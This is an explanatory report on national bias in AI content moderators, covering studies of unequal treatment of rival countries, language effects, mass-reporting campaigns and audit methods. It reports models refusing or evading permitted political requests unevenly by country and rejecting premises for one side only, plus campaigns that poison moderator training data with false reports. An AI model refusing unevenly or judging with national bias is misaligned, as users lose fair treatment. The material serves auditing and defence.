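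Using one model to grade others is risky, so two people also scored 50 of the pairs of answers without seeing Claude's scores. On the half chosen at random, Claude agreed with them fairly well (a kappa of 0.69, compared with 0.81 between the two people). On the other half, chosen because Claude and a second judge model disagreed about them, Claude's agreement with the people was only 0.24. The second judge still ranked the seven models in nearly the same order as Claude. The average scores are therefore more trustworthy than the score for any single pair.

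### Some rivalries matter more than others

China–Taiwan had the highest average score, at 5.33, followed by Russia–Ukraine (5.24), Israel–Palestine (4.85) and Iran–Israel (4.56). Greece–Turkey scored 3.13 and Ethiopia–Eritrea 2.89, both close to the control average of about 2.9. A platform moderating the Famagusta thread may therefore have less to worry about than one moderating arguments over Taiwan. Abboud and colleagues suggest that famous conflicts may appear more often in training text, or that developers may have added safeguards for particular countries.

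Scores depended on the model as well as the conflict. The two Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 1.63 and 2.43 points higher on rival pairs that included China than on other rival pairs. Gemma scored between 2.6 and 3.5 on every rival pair.

Claude also recorded which country came out better. Ukraine did in 176 pairs of answers and Russia in 28. South Korea beat North Korea by 192 to 23, Israel beat Iran by 171 to 22, and the United States beat China by 154 to 48. Greece had a smaller lead over Turkey, 97 to 62.

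These counts are less reliable than the scores. When the researchers hid the countries' names from Claude in a smaller sample, Iran's share of the favourable results against Israel rose from 13 to 36 percent, so some of the apparent favouritism may have come from Claude's judging. Results could also be lopsided for fictional countries. Aurelia beat Ferrum by 28 to 9, perhaps because Ferrum, Latin for iron, sounds more warlike.

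### Doubting the story for one side only

Qwen3.5-397B's analysis of a hypothetical Saudi airstrike on Yemeni civilians did not dispute that the strike could happen. When the scenario had Yemen drop the same bomb on Saudis, the response included an objection that Yemen's forces had no such weapon, but the legal conclusion was the same. Abboud and colleagues call this kind of objection a rejected premise and count it as unequal treatment if it appears for only one of the two countries.

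Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise for only one country in 22.3 percent of rival pairs and fully refused to answer for only one country in 18.0 percent. The figures for the larger Qwen model were 14.2 and 12.2 percent. No other model rejected the premise for only one country in more than 2.8 percent of pairs. Excluding pairs in which either answer rejected the premise lowered Qwen3.5-122B's unevenness score from 4.96 to 3.27, so much of its unevenness came from disputing the scenario.

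An objection like the one about Yemen may well be correct. A model with information about two armies will rate some events as more plausible than others, and it would be odd to call that prejudice. But a user who asks about Yemen's airstrike still gets a warning that a user who asks about Saudi Arabia's doesn't. Instructing the models to accept the stated facts lowered the two Qwen models' scores by 1.08 and 0.58 points.

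A model can also look fairer than it is when it refuses to answer about either country. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score on prompts about rival countries, but it refused 21.1 percent of them, usually for both countries.

### Does the bias come from the text or the training?

Developers build a language model in two main stages. During pre-training, a "base" model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. During post-training, it learns from examples and human preferences how to behave. Many researchers have assumed that a model's national biases come from the pre-training text.

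Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested this assumption on seven base models and their post-trained versions, each pair from a different company. They gave the models short descriptions of disputes between two countries. In one, one country's military aircraft strays over the border and the other country shoots it down. The models had to choose which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent measured the probability each model gave each answer, averaged over both orders of the countries' names. They used eight countries, which make 28 pairs.

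The results are in log-odds. A score of 0 is neutral, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1. The base version of Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, and the post-trained version scored +2.91. Post-training moved all three Western models against China and three of the four Chinese models towards it. The exception was Yi, from 01.AI.

Six out of seven is suggestive, but coin tosses would produce a split at least that lopsided one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. The base models were also less neutral than the title implies. Excluding one that behaved unlike the rest, their scores ran from −0.15 to −0.73, and −0.73 means odds of about two to one against China. All the models were small, and most are now old.

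The best evidence that training text matters is *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). Waight, Yang and colleagues searched the Chinese-language part of a public collection of training text and found that 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. The share reached 24 percent among documents that mentioned certain leaders and institutions.

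They then gave Llama 2 extra pre-training on scripted news, followed by ordinary post-training in English. After only 6,400 articles, almost 80 percent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news on the same topics had a weaker effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, but after training on more of the scripted news, it answered that China is a democracy.

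So training text can create a national bias that survives post-training, at least in one model. This is compatible with Bladon and Bent's measurements, because a base model may contain associations that a multiple-choice question doesn't bring out. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether post-training creates a preference or makes an existing one measurable. Their results are also weak evidence that text matters, since all seven base models became more favourable to China when the prompt was in Chinese, by between 0.06 and 0.81.

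They also cannot show which part of post-training was responsible, or whether any company intended the change. Governments may be another cause. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* notes that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content in their models.

Two models trained on similar text may still favour different countries. A platform's experience with one model is therefore poor evidence of how its successor will treat countries, even if both come from the same developer.

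### The same question in another language

People in a national flamewar often write in different languages, and a model's answers about a war can change with the language. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked three recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, how far they agreed with 20 statements about the war in Ukraine. Ten statements took Ukraine's side and ten took Russia's, such as the claim that force was justified to keep Ukraine out of NATO. Each model judged each statement ten times in each of 112 languages, giving 67,200 responses.

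The score is average agreement with the Russian statements minus average agreement with the Ukrainian ones, so it runs from −100 (wholly on Ukraine's side) to 100 (wholly on Russia's). The models favoured Ukraine in every language, but by very different amounts. The score was −70.5 in Ukrainian, −53.9 in Swedish, −45.0 in Russian, −42.7 in Mandarin and −27.3 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic.

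These differences resemble real political divisions. When Chupilkin matched languages to the countries where they are official, countries whose languages scored closer to Russia's side tended to have more people with a favourable view of Russia (a correlation of 0.57) and to have given Ukraine less aid relative to the size of their economies (−0.71).

Software translated the statements, and no independent speakers checked the translations. A model that is weak in Sango might also give middling answers to everything, which would pull its score towards zero and make it look friendlier to Russia. But this weakness can't explain the results in Russian or Mandarin, where the models are strong. Propaganda in the training text is one possible cause, although the study didn't trace any.

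The *Nature* paper found a similar effect for China. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same political questions asked in Chinese and in English, with both answers translated into one language and the labels removed. They picked the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they picked it about half the time. Waight and colleagues then tested 37 countries that each have a language spoken mostly in that country. In countries with less press freedom, models tended to give more pro-government answers in the local language than in English. GPT-3.5 is old, but the researchers report that the results also held for the newest models available when the paper came out.

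Writing the policy prompt in English might not stop a model from treating posts differently depending on their language. When Bladon and Bent translated only the description of the dispute into Chinese and kept the question in English, Mistral's score for China rose from −3.02 to −0.03. In moderation, the post takes the place of the description, so posts in Greek and Turkish might activate different associations even under the same English policy. Nobody seems to have tested whether this changes verdicts.

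### Rival histories and requests to be fair

Arguments about old wars are common in flamewars, and models often prefer one country's version. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) covers 109 historical events involving the United States, Britain, China or the Soviet Union. For each event, four models read a neutral description and two national accounts, then chose which account was correct or answered that both were equally right or both wrong.

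On disputes between the United States and China, GPT-4o-mini chose the American account 81 percent of the time, and GigaChat-Max, a Russian model, chose it 71 percent of the time. Llama 4 Maverick most often called the two accounts equally correct. GigaChat-Max also preferred the American account to the Soviet one, so a model doesn't always favour its maker's country.

It was apparently much easier to make the models partisan than neutral. When the researchers added a request for an unbiased answer free of stereotypes, GPT-4o-mini's preference for the American account rose from 81 to 83 percent, and GigaChat-Max's fell from 71 to 67 percent. When told to answer as a Chinese patriot, GPT-4o-mini chose the Chinese account 95 percent of the time.

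Country labels also changed the models' judgments. When the researchers stated which country each account came from, GigaChat-Max's preference for the American one fell to 14 percent, and it mostly called the accounts equal. When they swapped the labels, so that the American account appeared under China's name and vice versa, GPT-4o-mini rejected both accounts 43 percent of the time, which it had never done without labels.

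There were only 14 disputes between the United States and China, and the models are old. Preferring one account also isn't always bias, since that account may be more accurate. The weak effect of the request is still a useful warning. Bladon and Bent had somewhat more success when they told Qwen 2.5 to answer as neutrally as possible regardless of the countries involved. Its score for China on the question of who acted more justifiably fell from +3.09 to +1.37, which still means odds of about four to one. A line such as "be fair to both sides" in a policy prompt may help, but the model still needs to be tested for bias.

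### What chatbots refuse to write

Two large studies from 2026 measured refusals, not verdicts. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board asked ten commercial models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments. The models refused 14 percent of requests about places where people may freely criticise the authorities and 34 percent of requests about places that punish such criticism, even though the requests came from Australia. Taiwan was an exception among the free places. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 percent of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5 percent for Chile, Japan, Britain and the United States together.

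Some models had no such gap. Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests, and GPT-5.2 refused 23 percent for free places and 24 percent for restrictive ones. The Oversight Board couldn't determine what caused the differences.

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues collected over 700,000 replies from 15 models for *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, using sensitive questions and statements in 13 languages and connections from 12 countries. They found evasive replies in 14.3 percent of German contexts and 24.9 percent of Zulu ones. They use "content moderation" to mean how a chatbot answers its own user. Their classifier even counted a reply as moderated when the chatbot disagreed with a user who had called gay people a burden on society, a statement that a moderator would be right to flag.

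For moderation, the main concern these refusals raise is that a model might also decline to process posts about some countries.

### From a leaning to a verdict

An argument from any of these results to biased moderation needs four premises:

1. The model treats the two countries differently when it discusses them.
2. It still does so when it reads a post and applies a rule.
3. The rule leaves something undecided that the difference could affect.
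4. The difference is large enough to change verdicts, and it mostly works against the same side.

There is good evidence that models discuss some rivals differently, particularly Russia and Ukraine. For Greece and Turkey the evidence is thin.

It is much less certain that the difference persists when the model acts as a moderator. It might, because the same model would be doing both jobs, and the persona experiments by Civelli and colleagues showed that a political viewpoint can affect verdicts, at least when the prompt tells the model to adopt one. But Poli-Bias mostly asked for legal essays, which give a model many chances to vary its wording, while a moderator chooses between two labels. A model could describe one country's bombing more harshly than another's and still pick the same label for both.

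The severity ratings in Poli-Bias are the study's closest equivalent to verdicts. The ratings for the two versions of a scenario differed by an average of 0.37 points for rivals and 0.22 for controls, so rivalry added only 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. This is mildly reassuring, but the scenarios were so severe that most ratings were close to 10 and had little room to differ.

Asking a model to explain itself before it decides won't reliably reduce its preference for or against a country. When Bladon and Bent had models write a sentence or two of reasoning first, Qwen's preference for China shrank from +2.91 to +0.84, but Gemma's preference against China grew from −1.01 to −4.65.

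A moderator's leaning changes more verdicts when more posts are close calls. Suppose a moderator scores each post from 0 to 1 and removes those above 0.5, and its leaning adds 0.05 to the score of any post that attacks one country. The verdict changes only for attacks on that country that would otherwise have scored between 0.45 and 0.5. If a clear rule puts 10 of 1,000 posts in that range, the leaning causes at most 10 wrongful removals, whereas it could change up to 150 verdicts under a vague rule that puts 150 posts there.

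Even the direction of a model's bias is hard to predict. A model that sympathises with Ukraine in its essays might excuse insults against Russians, or its post-training might have made it especially careful about hatred of Russians because so many people post it. Both would be unequal enforcement, but they would harm opposite sides.

### Rules that need no view of the war

The argument is weakest for a narrow rule, such as one against insulting people for their nationality. A model can recognise "Russians are vermin" as an insult without knowing anything about Crimea, so a strong opinion about Crimea may make no difference.

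A model could still apply the rule unevenly when the target is unclear. "The Russians are murderers" could mean the army or the people. If a model has learned to associate Russia with atrocities, it might assume the post is about soldiers and leave it up, but take "the Ukrainians are murderers" as an attack on a people. More detailed instructions could reduce the problem, for example by having the model treat a bare nationality as meaning the people unless the post mentions an army, a government or a particular act. The model might then remove some fair criticism of states, but it would do so for both countries.

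### Rules that depend on the facts

A moderator has to judge the conflict itself if the rule concerns glorification, denial or misinformation. Suppose a platform bans praise for attacks on civilians, and a user posts "Heroes!" above a video of a drone hitting a building. The model has to decide whether the building was a military target. This decision resembles the legal classification task in Poli-Bias, so differences in how a model classifies two countries' attacks could carry over fairly directly to moderation.

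To enforce a rule against denying atrocities, a model must decide whether an atrocity happened. That is easy for the Holocaust, but for a disputed massacre in a Cypriot village, the model may have read far more of one side's account than the other's, or different accounts in Greek and Turkish. The studies of rival histories and of language are the most relevant to this problem, although neither tested such a rule.

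A model enforcing a misinformation rule could remove posts whose premises it rejects. If it rates Yemen as unlikely to have heavy bombs, it might take down a post about a Yemeni airstrike as false but leave up the same claim about Saudi Arabia. This unequal treatment is correct if Yemen lacks the bombs, but if its forces have since acquired them, the model will have removed a true report of an attack.

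The risk is greatest just after an attack, when people post the most. The model's training ended months earlier, so unless the platform supplies reliable news, the model can judge a claim only by its plausibility, given what it learned in training about the two countries. The platform could put established facts into the policy prompt, much as Abboud and colleagues told their models to accept the facts of a scenario. But someone would have to decide which facts are established, and an hour after a bombing there may be none that both sides accept.

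## How organised groups of users tilt enforcement

A moderator model can treat two nations alike on every post it reads and still remove far more harmless posts from one of them. This can happen when one side has more influence over which posts the model reads and how often.

The best-known way to tilt enforcement is mass reporting, which *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) defines as a joint effort to get an account or post "incorrectly taken down". Brigading means entering another community in large numbers, usually to drown out the people who belong there. Meta uses the word more broadly, for any repetitive mass posting or commenting that harasses or silences people. Vote manipulation means using many accounts, often fake ones, to push posts up or bury them. Reddit cancels close to two million inauthentic votes a day, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more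 AI*, though many presumably have nothing to do with national disputes.

Users can also slant the feedback a moderator model learns from, for example by filing false reports that become training examples. Some write text intended to mislead the model, and platforms need to test for this.

Visiting a rival community is not in itself brigading. The users Khare and colleagues followed across Reddit were, if anything, slightly less abusive outside their usual communities.

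### The same error rate on different numbers of posts

Suppose sides A and B each post 1,000 harmless comments. The model reviews only reported comments, and it wrongly removes 2 percent of the harmless ones it reviews, whichever side wrote them. A's supporters are organised, so B's comments attract many more reports.

| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reported and reviewed | 100 (10%) | 600 (60%) |
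| Wrongly removed | 2 | 12 |
| Share of harmless comments wrongly removed | 0.2% | 1.2% |

B's users are six times as likely to have a harmless comment removed. An auditor who checked only the model's verdicts would find a 2 percent error rate for each side and conclude that enforcement was even. To find the problem, the auditor has to count all comments, including those that never reached the model.

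Side A loses fewer harmless comments, and more of its abuse stays up. If the model catches 80 percent of the insults it reviews, and users report each side's insults at the same rate as that side's harmless comments, the model will remove 48 percent of B's insults but only 8 percent of A's.

A gap this wide can arise without coordination. Suppose each reader from the opposing side has a 1 percent chance of reporting a given harmless comment. The chance of at least one report is about 10 percent if 10 opponents read it and about 60 percent if 90 do. A country with nine times as many users in the thread could therefore produce the figures in the table.

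B's users might respond by organising too. If they reported 60 percent of A's comments, each side would lose 1.2 percent of its harmless comments. Enforcement would be even again, but with 24 wrongful removals instead of 14.

The effect disappears if the model reads every post. Reddit has moved in that direction. Its automatic enforcement against hate and violence covers all English text, with more languages to follow, according to Engadget. Until those languages are added, user reports probably matter more in a Greek or Turkish thread than in an English one.

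### Reporting the same post again

Even if the model reads everything once, reports still matter if each one triggers a new review. Removal normally ends the process, but a verdict of no violation leaves the post open to another report, so a group that keeps reporting a post needs only one mistake in its favour. If every review has an independent 2 percent chance of wrongly removing a harmless post, the chance of losing it within ten reviews is

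1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18 percent.

Ten reviews by one model are rarely independent, though, because a model tends to repeat its verdict on all but borderline posts. If it always removes the same 2 percent of harmless posts, ten reviews will remove no more of them than one would. If all its mistakes come from the 4 percent of harmless posts that it removes half the time, one review will remove about 2 percent of harmless posts and ten will remove nearly 4 percent. Reviews are closer to independent when different people do them, or when the platform changes the model or the policy prompt between them.

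So 18 percent is close to a worst case, and the figure for a single unchanged model is probably much lower. But the extra removals fall on borderline posts, which are common in flamewars.

An appeal may not reverse a mistaken ban. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that people whom Meta's AI bans by mistake can often appeal only to more AI. If the same model reviews the appeal, it may repeat the mistake.

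### When false reports train the next model

The effects of a reporting campaign can outlast the argument if the platform trains its next model on past decisions. In the example above, the model wrongly removed 12 of B's comments and 2 of A's. If nobody corrects those removals, the training data will contain six times as many harmless comments labelled as violations from B as from A. The next model might then learn to treat some of B's ordinary expressions as insults, and its error rate for B would rise even on posts nobody reported.

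*Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing* (Laufer and Grupen, 2022) distinguishes "weaponised" reports, which are false reports aimed at a person, from "poison" reports, which damage a platform's ability to tell true reports from false ones. A reporting campaign against one side's users could do both, whatever its organisers intended.

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes filtering content from known influence operations out of the training data for its AI models. That should help against propaganda that Meta has already identified, but it wouldn't remove false complaints from ordinary users.

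### Reporting campaigns in national conflicts

*Meta's Adversarial Threat Report, First Quarter 2022* (Nimmo and Agranovich, 2022) describes the clearest documented case, in which a network in Russia repeatedly reported people in Ukraine and Russia for invented violations. According to CNN (2022), the network had about 200 accounts, and its false reports often alleged hate speech. Gizmodo quotes Meta as saying that the network filed hundreds or even thousands of complaints against its targets and increased its reporting in mid-February, just before the invasion of Ukraine.

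The operation produced many complaints for its size. Its participants coordinated mainly in a cooking-themed Facebook group that had about 50 members when Meta closed it, according to *Facebook-owner Meta says it is considering steps to curb Russian government misinformation*.

A network in Vietnam had filed similar numbers of complaints against people who criticised the Vietnamese government. Gleicher notes that it relied mainly on authentic and duplicate accounts, so a platform can't stop mass reporting just by deleting fake users. The Vietnamese government said the accounts Meta removed belonged to "anti-state" elements, according to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam’s government*. This dispute was domestic, but the same method would work in disputes between countries.

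During the five-day border conflict between Thailand and Cambodia in July 2025, supporters of both countries also fought online. Thai officials counted more than 500 million online attacks, including spam reports to platforms, according to The Star's *Ceasefire fails online* (2025). That number can't be used to estimate the scale of mass reporting, because it comes from one party to the conflict and includes attempts to overload websites.

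A count of complaints also doesn't show how many posts were removed. The Russian and Vietnamese campaigns took place before language models did much of Meta's reviewing, and newer evidence is scarce. Meta's 2026 threat report covers fraud, covert influence campaigns, terrorism and spyware, but has no section on mass reporting.

### People who believe their reports

Many people who report an opponent's post probably believe it breaks the rules. *Call the (Bot-)Police* describes Instagram users who see themselves as guardians of authenticity and flag suspected bots together. The article calls this a form of digital vigilantism that can harm other users. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023) cites fans on the Chinese platform Weibo who openly organised reports against posts that criticised their favourite celebrities. People who report posts to defend a country may feel at least as justified.

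Crawford and Gillespie (2014) argue in *What is a flag for?* that the meaning of a report is far from straightforward. In a passage quoted in Tushnet's *Reading list* (2014), they point out that users have no flag for content that is troubling but worth preserving. If 500 people report a photo of a massacre, 500 others who think it should stay up have no button to press.

User reports still generally deserve some trust. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) found that the number of reports Yahoo Answers users filed was highly correlated with the number human inspectors upheld, and that a reported post was very likely to have broken the rules. The share of valid reports may be lower in flamewars, which are more heated than a question-and-answer site.

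### Harmless comments in large numbers

Brigading is hard for a moderator model to detect because each comment may be acceptable on its own. During the Thai–Cambodian conflict, a Facebook post by Thailand's suspended prime minister, Paetongtarn Shinawatra, received 16,000 comments. The Star reports that many repeated the phrase "Queen of drama in Thailand". A model that reads one comment at a time should leave the phrase up, since it mocks a politician without attacking anyone's nationality, but the harm comes from thousands of people posting it at once.

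Organised attacks may silence people even when moderators do nothing. *The Chilling* (Wang, Umashankar et al., 2025) studied replies to female journalists on Twitter, including nationalist abuse over coverage of China. Journalists tended to post more slowly after attacks, though this correlation may have other causes. About a third of the attackers and supporters also began attacking each other. A brigade can therefore provoke the other side into breaking the rules, and a moderator who arrives late may find violations from both sides and no sign of who started it.

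Coordinated posting is not always harmful, however. In *Israel-Hamas War on X*, Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026) searched 4.5 million tweets, nearly all from the ten weeks after 7 October 2023, for accounts that retweeted the same people or used the same words far more often than chance would explain. They found 11 groups totalling 541 accounts.

The researchers then examined the 191 posts that at least five members of one group had retweeted. GPT-5.2 classified 12 as misleading, and one researcher confirmed each classification. Only three groups had spread these 12 posts. One group mostly amplified accounts associated with Iran's supreme leader and spread contested claims about an explosion at a hospital in Gaza. Another promoted an Indian fact-checking organisation and its false claim that Al Jazeera had staged footage of dead bodies.

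Most of the other groups were running ordinary campaigns. One copied a Quaker organisation's appeal for a ceasefire, another shared a Muslim community's messages about peace, and a third asked for satellite internet in Gaza. Rude language did not indicate which groups spread falsehoods, since the most toxic group had no misleading posts and one of the least toxic had five.

The count of three groups is probably low. It leaves out a fourth group that copied and pasted one of the same hospital claims, because the researchers checked only retweets. Nobody manually checked the posts that GPT-5.2 cleared. The data also excluded tweets with racist or derogatory keywords, and only 0.03 percent of the tweets were in Hebrew, so the study can't show how much ethnic abuse either side coordinated. It also didn't cover user reports of posts.

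### When software chooses what moderators check

A platform can rely less on users' reports by having software choose which posts moderators check. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) studied this on 23 language editions of Wikipedia. A program estimated the probability that each edit was damaging, and a filter put a coloured flag on edits above certain thresholds. Volunteers then decided whether to undo the flagged edits.

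The researchers compared edits scoring just below a threshold with edits scoring just above it. The two groups were nearly identical in quality, so the flag probably caused any jump in how often volunteers undid the edits. Here are the average chances that volunteers would undo an edit.

| Flag and type of editor | Just below the threshold | Just above it |
|---|---|---|
| "Likely damaging", no account | 33.5% | 50.2% |
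| "Likely damaging", with account | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| "Maybe damaging", account without profile page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| "Maybe damaging", account with profile page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

When edits had no flag, volunteers undid those by people without accounts about twice as often as similarly scored ones by account holders. The "likely damaging" flag reduced that gap from 18 percentage points to about 6, mainly because volunteers undid more edits by account holders. But the "maybe damaging" flag widened the gap between people with and without profile pages from under 2 points to nearly 11.

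TeBlunthuis and colleagues also counted how often a third editor reversed the volunteer's decision. A reversal suggests that the decision was unfair. The "likely damaging" flag slightly lowered the share of decisions reversed for people without accounts, from 3.08 to 2.81 percent. They detected no change for people without profile pages.

This evidence concerns newcomers to Wikipedia rather than rival national groups, and people made the final decisions. Even so, the size of the jumps shows how much enforcement depends on which posts get a moderator's attention. In a flamewar, software flags could reduce the advantage of the side that reports more, but they might increase another inequality.

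### Making reports count for less

Reviewing each post only once would stop a group from reporting it until it comes down, but it would also make the model's misses permanent. With the error rates used above, a second independent review would raise the share of insults caught from 80 to 96 percent, while raising wrongful removals from 2 to about 4 percent. A sensible compromise is to allow another review only if the author edits the post, the rule changes or a reporter supplies new information.

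That last exception requires a reporting form with room for an explanation. A note that a word is a slur in the local dialect could help a moderator much more than a hundred identical complaints. Shim and Jhaver (2024), in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, had 2,936 Americans report posts through one of 54 versions of a form. Those who got a text box felt they had more of a voice.

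Platforms should also hide the number of reports from the model, because a post doesn't break a rule just by being unpopular. The Oversight Board unanimously cleared the watermelon picture of "From the river to the sea", even though 937 users had reported it. Hiding the number loses some information, since a sudden wave of reports might be the first sign of a threat in slang the model doesn't know. Platforms could still use the number to decide which posts a person should review first, but an organised group would then get its targets to the front of the queue.

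Neither measure helps with posts that nobody reports. The platform could review a random sample of these from both sides. This would reveal insults that one side's readers tolerate, and provide training examples that no campaign had selected. But reviewing more posts also means making more mistakes. If the model in the first example reviewed all 2,000 harmless comments, it would wrongly remove the same number from each side, 20, but the total would rise from 14 to 40.

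### Telling a campaign from a genuine complaint

A platform could treat reports from linked accounts as a single report, so that two hundred complaints organised in a cooking group would count as one. But people targeted by the same post also tend to report it together. If someone posts a call to burn down a village, its residents may share the link in a group chat and report it within minutes, and their accounts will look linked because they know each other.

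Giving less weight to new accounts would affect fewer genuine groups, but attackers can avoid the penalty by using older ones. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably so that they would look established by the time fraudsters or others used them.

Another option is to trust reporters according to how often moderators have upheld their past reports. If the moderator is biased, though, this makes the bias worse. A model that overlooks insults against Turks will reject many valid reports from Turkish users, and the platform will then give their later reports less weight. Having other users judge the reporters isn't necessarily better. The website Slashdot let its members rate moderators' decisions and withheld moderating privileges from moderators whose decisions were unpopular. In a national dispute, the larger side could use such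 a system to silence the smaller one.

Platforms also try to detect coordination directly. Reddit uses language models to look for "highly subtle, coordinated patterns of fake behavior", according to Engadget. In October 2026, X suspended 13,000 accounts with alleged links to Iran, China and Russia (Sunil, 2026, *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*). False reports may be getting harder to recognise by their wording. Laufer and Grupen found that spam calls to an American hotline in 2017 were often easy to identify, but warned that language models could produce complaints that resemble real ones.

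Coordination alone is a poor reason to punish anyone. In the study by Elmas and colleagues, a rule based only on coordination would have flagged the Quaker appeal along with the false claims about Al Jazeera. When the researchers simulated removing the 30 accounts that had most often spread posts already known to be misleading, coordinated retweets of those posts fell by 37 percent. Removing the 30 busiest accounts regardless of what they shared reduced those retweets far less. Moderators handling reports can likewise check whether the complaints are true before acting against the people who made them.

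The penalty for mass reporting also matters, because a platform may mistake the villagers for an organised campaign. If it merges their complaints into one, a moderator will still review the call to burn down their homes, but if it suspends their accounts, they won't be able to report the next one.

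## How to test a moderator for unequal enforcement

Auditors can test a moderator in two ways. They can run an experiment in which they write posts, swap the nations in them and see whether the verdicts change. This can show that a nation's name affects the verdict, but not how many people have lost posts because of it. Auditors can also collect real users' posts and check whether the moderator judged them correctly, which can show how many harmless posts each side lost but often doesn't explain why.

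### Writing the pairs

For example, auditors could use the following steps to test how a model enforces a rule against insulting people for their nationality in arguments between Greeks and Turks.

1. Write 400 posts modelled on real ones, half of them originally about each nation. Include clear insults, harmless remarks and plenty in between.
2. Make a swapped pair from each post by exchanging the two nations, along with any cities, flags or leaders that give them away.
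3. Show both versions to Greeks and Turks who haven't seen any verdicts, and ask whether the rule requires the same verdict for both. Rewrite or drop the pair if most people on either side say no.
4. Make control pairs from the same posts, using countries with no quarrel, such as Sweden and Norway, or invented ones.
5. Reword each original post slightly without changing its meaning or the nation in it.
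6. Run every text through the moderator several times, using the platform's real policy prompt.
7. Compare the verdicts.

A moderator's leaning mostly changes verdicts on close calls, so a test made up of blunt insults could miss it. Existing hate speech collections won't provide a good mix of posts. In one collection that Hartmann and colleagues used, 85 percent of the sentences containing neutral names for minority groups were labeled as hate speech.

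Auditors should also use more than one term for each nationality, such as "Turks", "Turkish people" and "people from Turkey", in case the model reacts to a particular word and not to the nationality. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), an audit of medical advice, used two personal names per group for the same reason.

The third step will remove many posts about history and most slurs, because they rarely have an exact counterpart. Auditors should publish the dropped pairs, since the test can't measure how the moderator treats posts like those.

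An English test may also miss problems in other languages. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) reports that Microsoft's Copilot chatbot blocked 93 percent of prompts about EU elections in English but only 23 percent in Greek. These figures measure refusals rather than verdicts on posts, but the gap is a good reason to repeat the test in Greek and Turkish.

The swapped pairs, control pairs and rewordings come to 2,000 texts. Running each one nine times makes 18,000 queries, which take five hours at one query a second. Finding enough Greeks and Turks to check the pairs will take much longer.

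### A result from 400 pairs

Call the nations A and B, and suppose the first run gives these verdicts.

| | Version about B removed | Version about B kept |
|---|---|---|
| Version about A removed | 250 | 42 |
| Version about A kept | 18 | 90 |

The moderator removed 292 of the posts about A (73 percent) and 268 of the posts about B (67 percent), a net gap of 6 percentage points. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, shows whether chance could easily explain the gap. It uses only the 60 pairs with mismatched verdicts:

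(42 − 18)² / (42 + 18) = 576 / 60 = 9.6

If the nation made no difference, each mismatch would be equally likely to go either way, so the split would be close to 30–30. Chance alone would produce a result of 9.6 or higher about twice in 1,000 tests (p ≈ 0.002). The size of the gap is less certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2 to 10 points.

The total of 60 mismatches, by contrast, is not evidence of bias by itself. Suppose 120 of the 400 posts are so borderline that the model removes each one half the time, whichever nation it names. Two runs on such a post will disagree half the time, so these posts alone would produce about 60 mismatches without any bias. An auditor could accurately report that 15 percent of verdicts changed when the nations were swapped, but about as many would have changed if the same posts had been run twice without the swap.

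Even a lopsided split may have nothing to do with politics. In the study by Abboud and colleagues, Aurelia's lead of 28 to 9 over Ferrum, another invented country, gives 9.8 on McNemar's test, slightly more than in the example above. That overstates how surprising the result is, because this was the most lopsided of eight invented pairs and many of the answers came from the same models. But the result still shows why auditors need several control pairs of countries. A gap of 6 points stands out if every control gap is within 3 points either way, but not if one of the control gaps is also 6 points.

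The 400 pairs should also come from 400 different posts. If auditors insert ten insults into each of 40 sentence templates, a quirk in one template can cause ten mismatches. Wang and Song allowed for this by treating all the texts from one template as a single unit when they calculated their margins of error, as did Abboud and colleagues.

It also matters which verdict in each mismatched pair was wrong. If the 42 posts removed only when they were about A are mostly insults, the moderator is failing to protect B by leaving up the same insults about B. If they are mostly harmless, the moderator is preventing people from discussing A. Because the auditors deliberately chose many borderline posts, the gap in an ordinary thread will probably be smaller than 6 points.

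### Comparing a swap with a rewording

Auditors need the rewordings as well as the repeated runs because a model may react to any change in a text. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) showed this with medical exam questions. DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 percent of its answers when they changed the patient's gender and 14.1 percent when they kept the gender and paraphrased one sentence, a difference that chance could easily explain.

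They then used two older Llama models to re-examine an earlier finding that patients' gender and writing style affected medical advice. Only five of 120 statistical tests found that editing these traits had a larger effect than rewording, and none of the five involved gender. The edits had more effect than running the model again in 14 of 24 comparisons, but 12 of those 14 effects disappeared when they were compared with rewordings, so repeated runs were too weak a baseline.

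The rewording should change about as much text as the swap. On one question, paraphrases that altered 5 percent of the text changed 6 percent of answers, while those that altered 60 percent changed 14 percent. If the swap turns "Turks are a nation of thieves" into "Greeks are a nation of thieves", a suitable rewording is "Turks are a nation of robbers", though it isn't perfect, because robbers use force and thieves may not. A rewording that changes the meaning will produce extra mismatches and could hide a real bias, so people from both nations should check the rewordings too.

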